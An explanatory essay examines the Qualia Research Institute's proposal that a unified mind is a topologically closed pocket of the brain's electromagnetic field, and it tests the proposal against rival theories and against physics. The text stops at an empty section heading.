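# The Qualia Research Institute's field-topology account of unified minds and its case against digital sentience

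## Why a theory of consciousness must explain where a mind ends

The field-topology account of consciousness tries to explain what physically makes one mind a single thing with an edge. On this account, a moment of experience is a closed region of a physical field, most likely the brain's electromagnetic field. This implies that today's digital computers have at most trivial experiences. The account comes from the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a nonprofit founded in 2018 by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Michael Edward Johnson. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. In *Qualia Research Institute*, a wiki entry about itself, QRI treats consciousness as a basic feature of the universe that obeys mathematical laws, and acknowledges that academics who favour electromagnetic theories are a minority.

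*Don't forget the boundary problem!* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) is the main statement of the account. According to their biographies in a later paper, Gómez-Emilsson is QRI's director of research and studied computational psychology at Stanford, and Chris Percy is a visiting research fellow at the University of Derby with a background in artificial intelligence. Gómez-Emilsson contributed the topological idea and the core arguments that consciousness must have effects. Percy reviewed the literature, drew up the list of five problems below and built the illustrative account meant to answer them.

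### From binding to boundaries

A person sitting in a garden sees a blue chair, smells the grass and feels a twinge in their back. Separate groups of neurons, some centimetres apart, process the colour, shape, smell and pain, yet one subject experiences them all at once. The binding problem is to explain how physically separate events in a brain come together in one experience.

Part of this is ordinary information processing. The brain has to connect "blue" with "chair" and with a location for the person to walk over and sit down, and neuroscientists have many candidate mechanisms for that. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, separate this processing from the question of experience, because many small, separate experiences could conceivably accompany the same processing. Another QRI wiki entry, *Binding Problem*, gives the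 example of a head containing one conscious entity for each sense and one for thinking, all exchanging reports. The thinking entity would have a vague hunch that something blue was nearby but would never see it.

If neurons join into one mind because they exchange signals, nothing limits how far that mind extends. Neurons in the cortex also exchange signals with the spinal cord and the gut and, through speech and hearing, with the neurons of other people, so "everything ends up bound together", as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy put it. A theorist can try to draw the boundary where connections become sparse, but must then say how sparse they have to be. Connections are also sparse between some parts of the brain, and a rule loose enough to include those parts in one mind may also extend the mind beyond the brain.

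The boundary problem is to explain why binding stops where it does, at about the scale of one person. The boundary is that of a first-person perspective, which here means only the place where an experience is had. This doesn't imply a sense of self, so a meditator who reports that the self has dissolved still has a first-person perspective.

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked in *My view of the world* why unified consciousness appears at the level of his own body, but not in a cell, an organ or the political state. The philosopher Gregg Rosenberg gave the question its first detailed treatment in 1998. *Causality and the Combination Problem* (Rosenberg, 2012) covers it again, starting with William James's example of twelve men who are each given one word of a sentence. Even when the men crowd together, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. Philosophers call this the combination problem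 and usually raise it as an objection to panpsychism, the view that experience in some simple form is a basic feature of the physical world.

Rosenberg thinks James picked the wrong difficulty, because "boundaries are harder to explain than combination." Plenty of things in nature combine: waves meeting on a beach become one wave, and two electric fields add up to a stronger one. He finds it harder to explain why combining starts and then stops. Without any combining, the world would hold countless flickers of experience and nobody who could think, and with unlimited combining it would hold a single cosmic mind. Animal minds fall between these extremes. Their boundaries cannot depend on how an observer divides up the world, since different observers count the same cell as an individual, as part of an organ or as part of an ecosystem, depending on their purposes.

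Few people had written about the boundary problem. In March 2023 Gómez-Emilsson and Percy searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers on consciousness, and found 92 that mentioned the "binding problem", 47 that mentioned the "combination problem" and 5 that mentioned the "boundary problem". They judged three of those five relevant. A keyword search finds only papers that use the name, so the neglect is probably a little less severe than these figures suggest. For instance, they do not cite the monograph *Combining Minds*, which has a section called "The Boundary Problem".

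### Five separate questions

Percy's list splits the boundary problem into five, because a mechanism can answer one part and leave the others untouched.

- The hard boundary problem is to say what makes the edge absolute. A person in a lecture hall feels the cramp in their own leg and does not feel the neighbour's cramp even slightly. Most physical quantities tail off gradually, so they are poor candidates for producing a difference like that.
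- The lower-levels problem concerns the parts of a person. The visual system is a busy and highly connected network. Does it have a perspective of its own, and if so, why is the person's perspective never just that one?
- The higher-levels problem concerns the wholes to which a person belongs, such as a choir singing in time or a city with its markets. Schwitzgebel, in *The Weirdness of the World*, has a chapter with the title "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious".
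- The private boundary problem concerns neighbours at the same level. Two people can sit with their heads touching, and neither gets the other's headache. (Some studies of conjoined twins suggest that this privacy is not absolute.)
- The temporal boundary problem concerns duration. A listener hears a musical note from start to finish as one thing. Is that one bounded experience lasting a second, or a string of shorter ones, and in that case what joins them? The answer also has to allow for general anaesthesia, which interrupts a person's experience and lets it resume.

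A panpsychist can reply to the questions about levels by accepting minds at every level. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy do not find that absurd, but they say it leaves unexplained why human experience is so reliably at the middle level. A selection effect may be part of the explanation, since only the level that controls speech can report its experience. It would not explain why that level has a sharp boundary.

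### What a field offers

At every point in space, an electromagnetic field has an electric and a magnetic component, each with a strength and direction. Together they determine the force on any charged particle there. Charged particles also generate the field. When a neuron fires, ions flow in and out of it, so each active neuron contributes to the field. These contributions add up to a single value at each point.

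Some theorists think the brain's electromagnetic field solves most of the binding problem. Neurons are separate and need something to join them, but the field they produce is continuous and already carries the information from all of them. Johnjoe McFadden places consciousness in the information that the field integrates, while Mostyn Jones places it in the field's energy. QRI counts Susan Pockett among those who identify consciousness with the field itself or with certain patterns in it. Hunt's *The goo that binds us* (2026) argues that separate processing streams for colour, motion and shape need special machinery to bring them together, whereas overlapping waves in one medium do not.

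The step from "one continuous thing" to "one experience" is a metaphysical assumption that no measurement of the field establishes, since a field has its own value at each point and a disturbance at one point takes time to reach another. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept this assumption and concede that their answer about boundaries depends on it. If continuity is enough for binding, a new difficulty follows, because the electromagnetic field extends beyond the skull and fills all of space. The field theorist then has to explain how one continuous field divides into separate minds.

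### Where the existing answers run out

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, gives the most exact existing answer to where a mind ends. It equates a mind with a set of units whose causal influence as a whole does not reduce to the influence of its parts. A number, phi, measures this irreducibility. A brain contains many overlapping sets with some phi, and under the theory's exclusion rule only the set with the highest value counts as a mind. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson grant that this gives every mind a precise boundary in theory. But nobody can yet compute phi for a real brain, so nobody can check whether the boundary includes the cortex and leaves out the cerebellum, as the theory's proponents expect.

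Percy and Gómez-Emilsson also worry about what happens when a different set comes to have the highest phi. This can happen merely because different neurons are firing, and the new set might neither overlap nor touch the old one. The person might stay with the old set, in which case a person is not always the largest consciousness in their own brain, or might jump to the new set with nothing crossing the space between. They offer the theory's defenders several ways out, including denying that any self persists from one moment to the next, and do not call the problem fatal.

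QRI's more aggressive objection is that, under integrated information theory, adding a single connection can replace two minds with one. If two identical networks are wired together one connection at a time, the phi of the combined network rises while the phi of each half stays the same. The change happens when one more connection makes the combined phi exceed that of each half, even if each network has billions of units. QRI finds this unacceptable because it assumes that small physical changes bring small changes in experience. A defender of integrated information theory who rejects that assumption can accept the sudden change.

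Tam Hunt (who edited the 2023 paper for its journal) and Jonathan Schooler propose a different mechanism in their general resonance theory. They start from panpsychism and suggest that tiny experiences merge when the systems that have them oscillate together. The slowest frequency that all the parts share sets the extent of the merged mind. But people also synchronise, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy note with the examples of choirs and rhythmic dancing, so the theory seems to imply that their minds could merge too. Some resonance theorists welcome this. *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness* (Hunt, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Young, Robbins and others that offers synchronised fields as a physical basis for "group consciousness". Hunt has suggested that each nested level of resonance may have its own consciousness, which again raises the question of why ours is at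 a middle level. Alternatively, there might be a threshold beyond which resonance between people fails to merge them, which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think is worth testing.

Field theorists mostly appeal to distance. The brain's field weakens roughly with the cube of the distance from its source, so doubling the distance leaves about an eighth of the strength. Jones argues that there is no telepathy because consciousness sits in strong, very local fields around flowing ions, so nothing relevant gets out of the head. McFadden adds that the conductive fluid around the brain shields it from outside fields. This explains privacy reasonably well, but it helps much less at the lower levels, since one brain contains many small regions with strong fields and Jones would need to say which of them is the person. It also doesn't give a mind a hard edge, because the field weakens steeply with distance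 but never reaches zero, so someone would have to choose the cutoff.

### Whether the edge is real

All of this assumes that experience has a sharp boundary, which it may not. Experience can seem to fade out gradually when one attends to the margins of awareness, such as the hum of a refrigerator just before one notices it.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy have two replies to the objection that a mind's edge can seem fuzzy. First, they distinguish a mind's contents from its container. They argue that the contents thin out as someone drifts off to sleep, but what remains is still inside a boundary. Second, they need only the weaker claim that the edge is hard some of the time, because even an occasional hard edge requires a mechanism. They acknowledge that this rests on introspection, either the reader's own or other people's reports of theirs. They offer no independent reason to believe in a hard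 edge to readers who look inward and find only a fuzzy one.

The other challenge is that the sharp edge is an illusion, a simplified picture that the brain produces of a continuous reality. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy respond that someone would then have to explain how the brain produces the illusion and what evolutionary use it has. They add that an illusion of unity is itself an experience in which several pieces of information are present together, so it needs binding too. That seems right, and Percy and Gómez-Emilsson later make a similar point against people who deny that consciousness is unified, arguing that anyone who has seen two words at once has had something bound. But both arguments support binding much better than they support a hard boundary, since several things could be present together in an experience that has no exact edge. Neither argument works against a thoroughgoing illusionist,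 who denies that there are experiences in the relevant sense. QRI accepts that such a person can deny many of the properties that motivate the problem.

### Three requirements

For readers who do accept a hard edge, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy set three conditions that they want a boundary-making mechanism to meet.

Gómez Emilsson and Percy argue that consciousness should have effects. Something is epiphenomenal if a process produces it but it has no effect on that process, like a steam train's whistle, which does nothing to drive the wheels. If consciousness were epiphenomenal, they argue, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that evolution had equipped every human with it. This argument is suggestive at best, because the coincidence is smaller if experience accompanies some useful process, as a thump accompanies a heartbeat. Integrated information theory looks vulnerable here, because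 having the highest phi does not change what a network does next. In their 2024 Tucson talk, *Electromagnetic Field Topology as a Solution to the Boundary Problem of Consciousness*, Gómez Emilsson and Percy narrowed the requirement to the boundary of consciousness. They said that raw feelings might lack effects "in a sense", but that the boundary around them cannot, given how well it tracks the computations people perform every day.

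It should also involve no strong emergence. Behaviour is weakly emergent when it follows from the laws governing the parts, however surprising it looks from outside. Their example is a traffic jam, which consists only of cars responding to nearby cars, yet keeps each of them below ten miles an hour. Strongly emergent behaviour does not follow from the laws of the parts. QRI illustrates it with the video game Tetris, where a completed row disappears even though this does not follow from how individual blocks move, and suspects that nature contains no real cases. A 2026 review, *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, explains why this condition is hard to meet: temperature and pressure follow from the behaviour of particles, but consciousness seems to require strong emergence. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy apply the condition to the boundary, which would have to follow from physics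 as a jam follows from the behaviour of cars. They adopt as an axiom that there is experience inside the boundary.

The last condition is frame-invariance, which means the boundary should be the same for all observers, however they move relative to one another. Under special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about whether two distant events happened at the same time. If binding required neurons to fire at exactly the same instant, a brain that was unified for its owner would not be unified for someone walking past. Taken strictly, even small movements of tissue within the brain would break its unity.

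For two points 15 centimetres apart, an observer at walking pace and a stationary one would disagree about timing by about two billionths of a billionth of a second, while neurons operate on a scale of thousandths of a second. Relativity is therefore a problem only for theories that require exact simultaneity, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy allow that frame-invariance may not be strictly necessary. They ask anyone who permits some discrepancy how much is allowed, and why that amount. They turn to topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, because they expect a closed shape to stay closed for every observer.

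## How a closed region of a field would make one mind

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the field's own shape divides it, a process they call topological segmentation. A field line is a curve that follows the direction of the field at every point, and some field lines form closed loops. Whether a line closes is a topological property. QRI calls a region sealed off by closed lines a pocket. A pocket has limits in time as well as in space.

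A pocket in the field is roughly like a leg of a balloon dog. The balloon is still a single piece of rubber, but a twist seals off the air in the leg from the air in the body, and squeezing the leg changes its shape without undoing the twist. Unlike the balloon, a pocket has no skin, and its edge is only a pattern in the same field that lies on both sides of it.

### From firing neurons to a pocket

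As neurons fire, the pattern of their field changes constantly, and on this account part of it sometimes forms a closed region. While the region stays closed, energy in the field's own range of frequencies cannot leave, so the information the field encodes stays inside. Sound and X-rays, for example, can still pass through. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy take it as an axiom that the closed region is a first-person perspective.

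The field in the pocket also affects the neurons there. As different neurons fire, the pocket collapses, normal exchange with the surroundings resumes and another pocket forms. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy expect pockets to form reliably because part of the brain evolved to produce them as an aid to processing information.

The field's effect on neurons doesn't have to be large. Most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and people experience themselves as making relatively few decisions. When a network is finely balanced between two outcomes, a small push from a field that combines the results of many brain systems could settle which one occurs. This depends on whether the brain's field influences neurons, which is an empirical question.

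The pocket's edge isolates only the field. Nerve fibres still cross it and carry signals in and out, as they must if the experience is to contain anything about the outside world. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on signalling between neurons will ask why the field's isolation should matter, and the only reply available is the axiom that the field has the experience.

### Answers to the five problems

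The topological account answers the hard boundary problem most directly, because a loop is either closed or open and nobody has to choose a cutoff. Rival field theories mostly rely on matters of degree. For instance, Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness*, describe McFadden's boundary as including every neural network whose field is strong and synchronised enough to rise above the background noise. Topology does better than this, provided that experience has a sharp edge. A speaker at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's conference (AAP, 2026) counts topological segmentation among many "inventive solutions" to the boundary problem in the talk's abstract, but then questions whether experience has boundaries at all.

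Binding inside the edge still depends on the assumption that the field is unified, not on the field's topology. Percy and colleagues acknowledge that physics has not settled whether fields are objects in their own right or a convenient way to describe what particles do, as an ocean wave is a pattern in moving water. If fields are just a description, their unity may be only a feature of that description.

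Within a pocket, some features belong together more closely than others, as the green of a tennis ball belongs with its shape. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that a structure such as a vortex could hold these features together without closing completely. If it closed completely, the green ball would become a separate subject.

QRI accepts that every pocket has its own perspective, whether it is smaller than a neuron or larger than a brain. One person might contain dozens of pockets or billions. Nearly all would be what QRI calls "mind dust", tiny, short-lived experiences that do not join into a complex mind.

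Rosenberg had already rejected this kind of answer as "panpsychism run wild" because he found such an indiscriminate explanation unilluminating. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that people already accept absurdly large numbers of things, including 30 trillion cells in a human body and about 20 quadrillion ants on Earth, each of which may have a rudimentary consciousness. This reply weakens the intuition that there would be too many minds, but it doesn't answer Rosenberg's objection, because the middle level still needs explaining.

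They suggest that memory explains this, because only one pocket in a brain encloses the electromagnetic activity coming from immediate memory, which holds the last few moments. That pocket contains information about what just happened, so it can have a sense of persisting, while the others vanish without one. They argue that only one pocket does this because a given piece of electromagnetic activity can be inside only one closed pocket at a time. For several pockets to qualify, the memory system would have to send similar output to different parts of the brain, and that redundancy may not have evolved.

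The assumption that only one pocket is linked to memory is fairly fragile. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy do not specify which parts of the brain supply immediate memory, and if several do, several pockets might qualify. Nesting would also break the argument, since anything inside an inner pocket is also inside the outer one. In their Tucson talk, they described simultaneous pockets as non-overlapping, but added that "perfect pocket nesting may be possible". Even if only one pocket qualifies, it is identified as the human mind by its access to memory, which topology does not supply.

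Privacy is easier to explain, because on this view the barrier between minds is mostly technological. Two people's pockets might merge in principle, though only for as long as a pocket lasts, and bringing the relevant brain tissue close enough together would probably destroy whatever was generating the pockets. If it did work, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think the result might be better described as a new perspective than as a merger. They suspect that conjoined twins with some shared awareness have separate pockets that receive the same information.

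### A note that lasts one second

The answer to the temporal problem also depends on memory. Suppose that each pocket lasts 30 milliseconds and someone hears a violin note for one second. The note is spread over about 33 pockets, none of which contains all of it. The first contains the start of the note and a memory of silence. The seventeenth, half a second in, contains 30 milliseconds of sound and a memory that the note was already sounding. Each pocket is a separate first-person perspective, and the later pockets contain the impression of one listener hearing one long note.

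Long-term memory likewise makes a person seem to last over a lifetime. This fits how people change over decades and how memory disorders can disrupt a sense of self. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy ask whether the person who wakes after an interruption such as general anaesthesia is really the same one, or only linked to the earlier one by a fallible memory. On their account, no subject lasts longer than a pocket, but they think that whether to call a person's persistence real or illusory may be a matter of taste.

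Thirty milliseconds is one of several estimates of how long a pocket lasts. The 2023 paper suggests "perhaps a few milliseconds". Gómez-Emilsson (2023), in *The View From My Topological Pocket*, prefers a few dozen and doubts that a pocket could last longer than a hundred. He bases this on gamma oscillations, a brain rhythm of about 40 cycles per second, or 25 milliseconds per cycle. It would take roughly that long for small pockets across the cortex to synchronize and merge, and for waves to bounce back and forth inside the merged pocket.

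The philosopher David Pearce, who identifies an experience with a quantum state spanning the brain, thinks experiences are far shorter. A warm brain would destroy such a state within femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). The physicist Max Tegmark took this as a reason to reject quantum explanations of binding, but Pearce accepts that experiences are that short.

| Proposal | One moment of experience | Moments in a one-second note |
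|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Emilsson and Percy | A few milliseconds | About 330, at 3 milliseconds each |
| Gómez-Emilsson | A few dozen milliseconds | About 33, at 30 milliseconds each |
| Pearce | A couple of femtoseconds | About 500 trillion, at 2 femtoseconds each |

In the 2026 blog post *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*, Gómez-Emilsson disagrees with Pearce because of what experience is like, but leaves the exact duration of a pocket to measurement. Introspection is poor evidence on this point, because if memory produces the sense of duration, a chain of very short pockets could feel the same as a chain of longer ones.

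### What the edge is made of

The same post revises the account in several ways. It is rough, and Gómez-Emilsson calls it "another Hail Mary effort" and says it was written with heavy help from the AI model Claude.

One revision rules out defining a pocket as the region enclosed by the points where a field is zero. Suppose a field along a line has the value x² − 1 at each position x. It is zero at −1 and 1, so the stretch between them would be a pocket. Adding 2 everywhere gives x² + 1, which is never zero, so the pocket disappears. But both fields have the same derivative, 2x, so they change from place to place in the same way. If the laws of physics depend only on those changes, everything behaves the same with or without the pocket. The pocket would then be epiphenomenal, which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy wanted to avoid.

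This argument applies only to quantities whose zero point is a convention, such as voltage, where only differences drive a current. It doesn't apply to the strength of an electric field, because adding a constant electric field everywhere would push on every charge. The argument therefore rules out drawing a mind's edge at a chosen voltage. This affects the original proposal, because the 2023 paper mentions surfaces of equal voltage, alongside field lines, as a way to describe the field's topology.

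Gómez-Emilsson wants the edge to depend on quantities that such shifts don't change, like the winding number. A field can be drawn as arrows on a page. In most places neighbouring arrows point in nearly the same direction, but no direction fits at the centre of a whirlpool, which is called a topological defect. The arrows make one full turn along a loop around the centre. The number of turns, called the winding number, is always whole, so it can't shrink gradually, and a defect disappears only when it meets an opposite one. Adding a vortex and an anti-vortex to a field of parallel arrows makes some of the lines that follow the arrows close into loops and enclose a region. The region disappears when the two defects cancel out.

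*From Neural Activity to Field Topology*, an earlier post on Gómez-Emilsson's blog Qualia Computing, gave defects a larger role, treating each one as a kind of observer within the pocket. This was meant to explain why people who take the psychedelic DMT often report meeting other beings. The drug would fill the field with vortices, each with its own point of view. The 2026 post rejects the idea that experience is located at a defect, which seems to remove the basis for this explanation.

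Gómez-Emilsson concludes that experience occupies the pocket's whole volume and that defects only mark its boundary. Placing experience in a defect was attractive because a defect carries more information than an ordinary point. The tip of a pyramid, for example, is a single point where several faces meet. If a whole pocket could shrink to a defect without losing detail, the entire experience would be in one place, with no parts left to combine. But finer detail requires shorter wavelengths, and packing a pattern into a point would require infinitely short ones. The brain's coordinated activity is much too slow and coarse for that.

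### Four dimensions and many paths

Spreading experience over a volume brings back the problem that shrinking it was meant to solve. Each point in a field responds only to its immediate surroundings, and Gómez-Emilsson concedes that closing the boundary doesn't change this. The proposed solution is to treat the pocket as a four-dimensional object, extended in time as well as space. A signal can cross the pocket in a few tens of milliseconds, so the pocket's parts can affect one another within a single moment of experience, though not within an instantaneous snapshot.

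Gómez-Emilsson argues that the time slices of a lasting pocket come from a choice of coordinates and are not real parts of it, so the pocket is more than a stack of shorter experiences. Relativity gives this some support, since observers in relative motion would slice the same pocket differently.

However, being able to exchange signals is not the same as being experienced together. William James's twelve men could tell one another their words within a minute, and there would still be no single experience of the whole sentence that spanned the men and the minute. The argument therefore still relies on the original axiom that the closed boundary makes the difference. It also depends on how long pockets last, although Gómez-Emilsson describes the framework as neutral about this. If a pocket several centimetres wide lasted two femtoseconds, no signal could cross it, because light travels less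 than a thousandth of a millimetre in that time.

In the Tucson talk, consecutive pockets did not overlap, and only memory connected them. In the 2026 version, consecutive pockets overlap in time, and information about the recent past enters the next pocket during the overlap. If 30-millisecond pockets overlapped by 10 milliseconds, the violin note would take about 50 of them. The overlap fits badly with the argument for a single memory-linked pocket, because two pockets would exist during each overlap and only one of them could enclose the output of memory.

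Gómez-Emilsson uses path integrals to describe what happens inside a pocket. In quantum physics, a path integral gives the probability of a system going from one state to another by adding up contributions from every possible history in between. Qualia Computing had earlier suggested that a pocket's experience arises from "the superposition of all possible paths" within it. The more modest 2026 claim is that mathematics that treats a bounded region of spacetime as a whole suits a four-dimensional pocket better than mathematics that updates a snapshot point by point. Gómez-Emilsson says that writing down a path integral does not explain consciousness, and leaves open what dynamics would combine the many histories into one state.

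Even the modest claim may do little to show that a system is unified. Physicists can often describe the same system with a path integral or with equations that work point by point, and get the same predictions. Choosing the path integral does not make the system any more unified.

### The search for a definite structure

QRI has not settled on which topological feature makes a mind. Its candidates have included closed magnetic field lines, pairs of vortices and the numbers that count how loops wind or link. Gómez-Emilsson presents the argument as a constraint on possible answers and acknowledges that it does not identify the physical structure. The 2023 paper also left the size of the pockets open. It offered segmentation as a tool for other field theorists, so that McFadden might look for pockets as large as the brain and Jones for tiny ones along ion channels.

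A continuous field may not be enough. Someone still has to specify which field, and which kind of activity in it, hosts consciousness, and Gómez-Emilsson worries that this choice again comes from an outside observer. In another post, *Fixed Buckets Can’t (Phenomenally) Bind*, he goes further and argues that only systems whose units emerge from their own dynamics could bind experience even in principle. Whether the brain is such a system is an open question. If the stronger claim is right, finding closed pockets in the brain's field would not by itself show that they are minds.

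Gómez-Emilsson and Percy presented their attempt to formalise the approach at the Models of Consciousness conference in Copenhagen in October 2026. According to Qualia Computing's *QRI Copenhagen Meetup on October 23rd; and Reflections on Models of Consciousness^7* (2026), they want a theory to complete five steps:

1. Specify the physical substrate and how to represent it mathematically.
2. Define its dynamics, meaning how it changes over time.
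3. Establish which transformations preserve the relevant structure.
4. Construct the segmentation.
5. Explain what the resulting segments mean for experience.

For the electromagnetic version, the first three steps have fairly standard answers: the electromagnetic field, the laws that govern it, and the changes of viewpoint that relativity allows. Step four needs the topological feature that is still missing, and step five has so far rested on an axiom. The talk also gave criteria for a plausible segmentation, such as rich internal dynamics and non-arbitrary causal significance, though Gómez-Emilsson grants that some are more contestable than others. The work will appear in a chapter of a *Journal of Consciousness Studies* collection that David Skrbina and Tam Hunt are editing.

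The pair now see a deeper challenge in explaining how activity spread across space can be one experience with causal power, and this has led them to explore nonclassical physics. The proposal could lose one of its selling points as a result. In the 2023 essay, Gómez-Emilsson contrasted field topology, which has enormous effects in solar flares, with quantum coherence, which typically survives only over tiny distances and for very short times. A quantum version would have to explain how coherence could last long enough and extend far enough to matter in a brain.

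## Whether physics and the brain allow such regions

The topological account requires that closed field lines separate a region from its surroundings, that every observer agree the lines are closed, and that the closure affect what the brain does. Physics gives little support to the first two claims. There is good evidence that field topology can have effects and that the brain's field influences neurons, but neither finding shows that regions enclosed this way have any effect.

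### Closed lines and the flow of energy

QRI's wiki describes field lines as showing how energy flows through a field. If they did, closed lines would trap energy, because energy following them would go round and round without leaving. But an electric field line shows the direction of the force on a positive charge, as the same wiki entry also says. The flow of energy has a different direction, that of the Poynting vector:

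S = E × B / μ₀

Here E and B are the electric and magnetic fields and μ₀ is a constant. Because S is a cross product, it is at right angles to both fields, so energy never flows along field lines. Where there is an electric field but no magnetic field, S is zero and no energy flows, whatever the shape of the field lines.

The magnetic field lines around a current-carrying wire are closed loops. Suppose a voltage V drives a current I through a wire of length L and radius a. At the wire's surface, the electric field is V/L, pointing along the wire, and the magnetic field is μ₀I/2πa, pointing around it. The Poynting vector S therefore points straight into the wire, with magnitude VI/2πaL. Multiplying this by the surface area, 2πaL, gives VI, which is the rate at which the wire heats up, so all the energy that heats the wire comes in through the closed loops.

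Light and radio waves also pass through these closed field lines, because electromagnetic fields in empty space add together. Two torch beams can cross without disturbing each other for the same reason.

Materials can trap electromagnetic energy. A metal box keeps radio waves in because charges in the metal move and cancel the field, and light can circle inside a glass bead by reflecting off the inner surface. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy mention this kind of reflection as another way to produce closed electromagnetic activity, but the reflection depends on a change of material at the edge. Neurons might conceivably provide something similar, since they respond to fields in complicated ways, but then the boundary would be a feature of the tissue as much as of the field.

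### Knots of light

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite knotted beams of light, described by William Irvine and Dirk Bouwmeester in 2008, as an example of closed structures without material walls. The beams obey Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, and their field lines form a Hopf fibration, which fills space with circles that are each linked with every other. *Tying knots in light fields* (Irvine 2013) extends this to a family of solutions whose lines form every knot that can be wound around a doughnut. In the original solution, the electric, magnetic and energy-flow lines all start out with the same linked structure, at right angles to one another, so the energy flow forms closed loops at least at that moment.

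However, according to *Numerical simulation of knotted solutions for Maxwell equations* (2020), a knot of light can keep its topology only if the field is "null". This means that the electric field E and the magnetic field B are perpendicular everywhere, and that E is equal in strength to B multiplied by the speed of light, c. Energy in a null field moves at the speed of light, and a free pulse travels away and spreads out. Light covers 9,000 kilometres in the 30 milliseconds that a pocket might last, so such a knot would not stay inside the brain.

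Brain tissue is full of charges, conducts electricity and has fields that change slowly. Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, note that modellers commonly use an electrostatic equation for the field outside neurons. An electrostatic field cannot have closed field lines, because the voltage falls along each line and a closed line would return to its starting point at a lower voltage than it began with.

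A changing magnetic field creates closed electric field lines, but the brain's magnetic field is extremely weak. Even a field of one nanotesla, a generous estimate, oscillating 40 times a second across a region 10 centimetres wide would produce an electric field of about six billionths of a volt per metre. The fields around neurons are around one volt per metre, more than a hundred million times stronger.

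Magnetic lines are a more natural candidate, since they have no ends. But the Earth's magnetic field is about 50 microtesla, at least 50,000 times stronger than the brain's. The two fields add together, so the lines of the total field run almost straight through the head. To find closed loops on the scale of a brain region, someone has to subtract the Earth's field first, and the topological account was supposed to avoid that kind of choice by an outside observer.

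A defender could count only fields that oscillate at the brain's own frequencies, which would exclude the Earth's steady field. But household wiring commonly produces fields of tens of nanotesla at 50 or 60 cycles per second, close to the gamma rhythm that Gómez-Emilsson links to pockets. If closed magnetic lines mark the edge of a mind, ordinary electrical appliances should be disrupting minds all the time, yet people don't lose consciousness when they stand next to a fridge.

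### What a moving observer finds

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy chose topology partly because they wanted every observer to agree on where a mind ends. In the 2023 essay, Gómez-Emilsson argued that switching to a moving observer's viewpoint only squeezes and shears a field, and that this can't open a closed line. His argument holds for a curve fixed in spacetime, but a moving observer also measures different electric and magnetic fields, because motion mixes the two.

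For an observer moving at velocity v, the magnetic field at right angles to the motion is

B′ = γ(B − v × E/c²)

where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), which is very close to 1 at everyday speeds. A charge at rest has no magnetic field, so B is zero and this becomes

B′ = −γ v × E/c²

The charge's electric field points straight outwards. The cross product is at right angles to both that direction and the motion, so the field lines of B′ are closed circles around the line of motion. They fill the space around the charge for an observer moving past it, but an observer at rest relative to the charge finds no magnetic field lines.

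At ordinary speeds the effect is tiny. Someone walking through an electric field of one volt per metre would measure a magnetic field of about 10⁻¹⁷ tesla. But whether a field line is closed doesn't depend on how strong the field is. Ignoring very weak loops would require a cutoff in field strength, and topology was appealing because it didn't need one.

Gómez-Emilsson raised a related doubt in the same essay. Creon Levit had made technical points suggesting that some topological features of the electromagnetic field depend on the observer. Gómez-Emilsson had not yet fully understood the argument and was "not 100% sure" that all of these features were invariant. In the 2026 post on mind dust, Gómez-Emilsson says that field topology does not change with the observer, and does not mention the doubt.

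Plasma physicists have faced the same difficulty. A plasma is a gas of charged particles. In 1958, William Newcomb proved that if a magnetic field line joins two bits of a perfectly conducting plasma, they stay joined by one as they move. Pegoraro (2012), in *Covariant form of the ideal magnetohydrodynamic "connection theorem" in a relativistic plasma*, restated this theorem in a form that holds for all observers.

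The theorem assumes that E + v × B = 0, where v is now the plasma's velocity, so the electric field is zero in the plasma's own rest frame. It follows that E · B = 0, meaning the two fields are perpendicular wherever both exist, and that E is weaker than cB. All observers agree on whether these two conditions hold, but they still disagree about which events are simultaneous, and a field line is a curve drawn at a single moment. Pegoraro solves this by shifting the two ends of the line along the paths of the moving plasma until they are simultaneous for the new observer.

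In *Covariant Magnetic Connection Hypersurfaces*, Pegoraro (2016) goes further and replaces each field line with the two-dimensional surface it sweeps out in spacetime. Observers agree about which bits of plasma lie on the same surface, and each observer's field line is a slice through that surface. Pegoraro left open how to extend more complicated topological properties, such as the braiding of lines, to these surfaces.

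The charge at rest satisfies E · B = 0 but fails the other condition, because it has an electric field but no magnetic field. The brain also fails it. Even with the generous figure of one nanotesla for the brain's magnetic field, cB is only 0.3 volts per metre, less than the electric field around neurons. Tissue also has electrical resistance, because its ions collide with water molecules. Pegoraro (2015), in *Generalised relativistic Ohm's laws, extended gauge transformations and magnetic linking*, explains that some departures from perfect conduction still leave a modified magnetic field attached to the plasma, but that resistance normally doesn't.

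None of this rules out a frame-independent pocket. Its definition would have to pick out a region of spacetime, including when the region begins and ends, using only quantities on which all observers agree. One such quantity is E² − c²B². Observers agree on the surface where it equals zero, and zero is not an arbitrary threshold, so this boundary avoids the objection to drawing a mind's edge at a chosen voltage. But energy can cross the surface freely, and there is no obvious reason for an experience to stop there.

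It would be easier to define the pocket by the field that an instrument at rest in the brain would measure. Any observer could calculate that field and get the same answer. But this approach would also rescue some theories rival to QRI's. For example, a theorist who holds that binding requires neurons to fire at exactly the same time could specify that the timing is measured at rest in the brain.

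### Topology with effects

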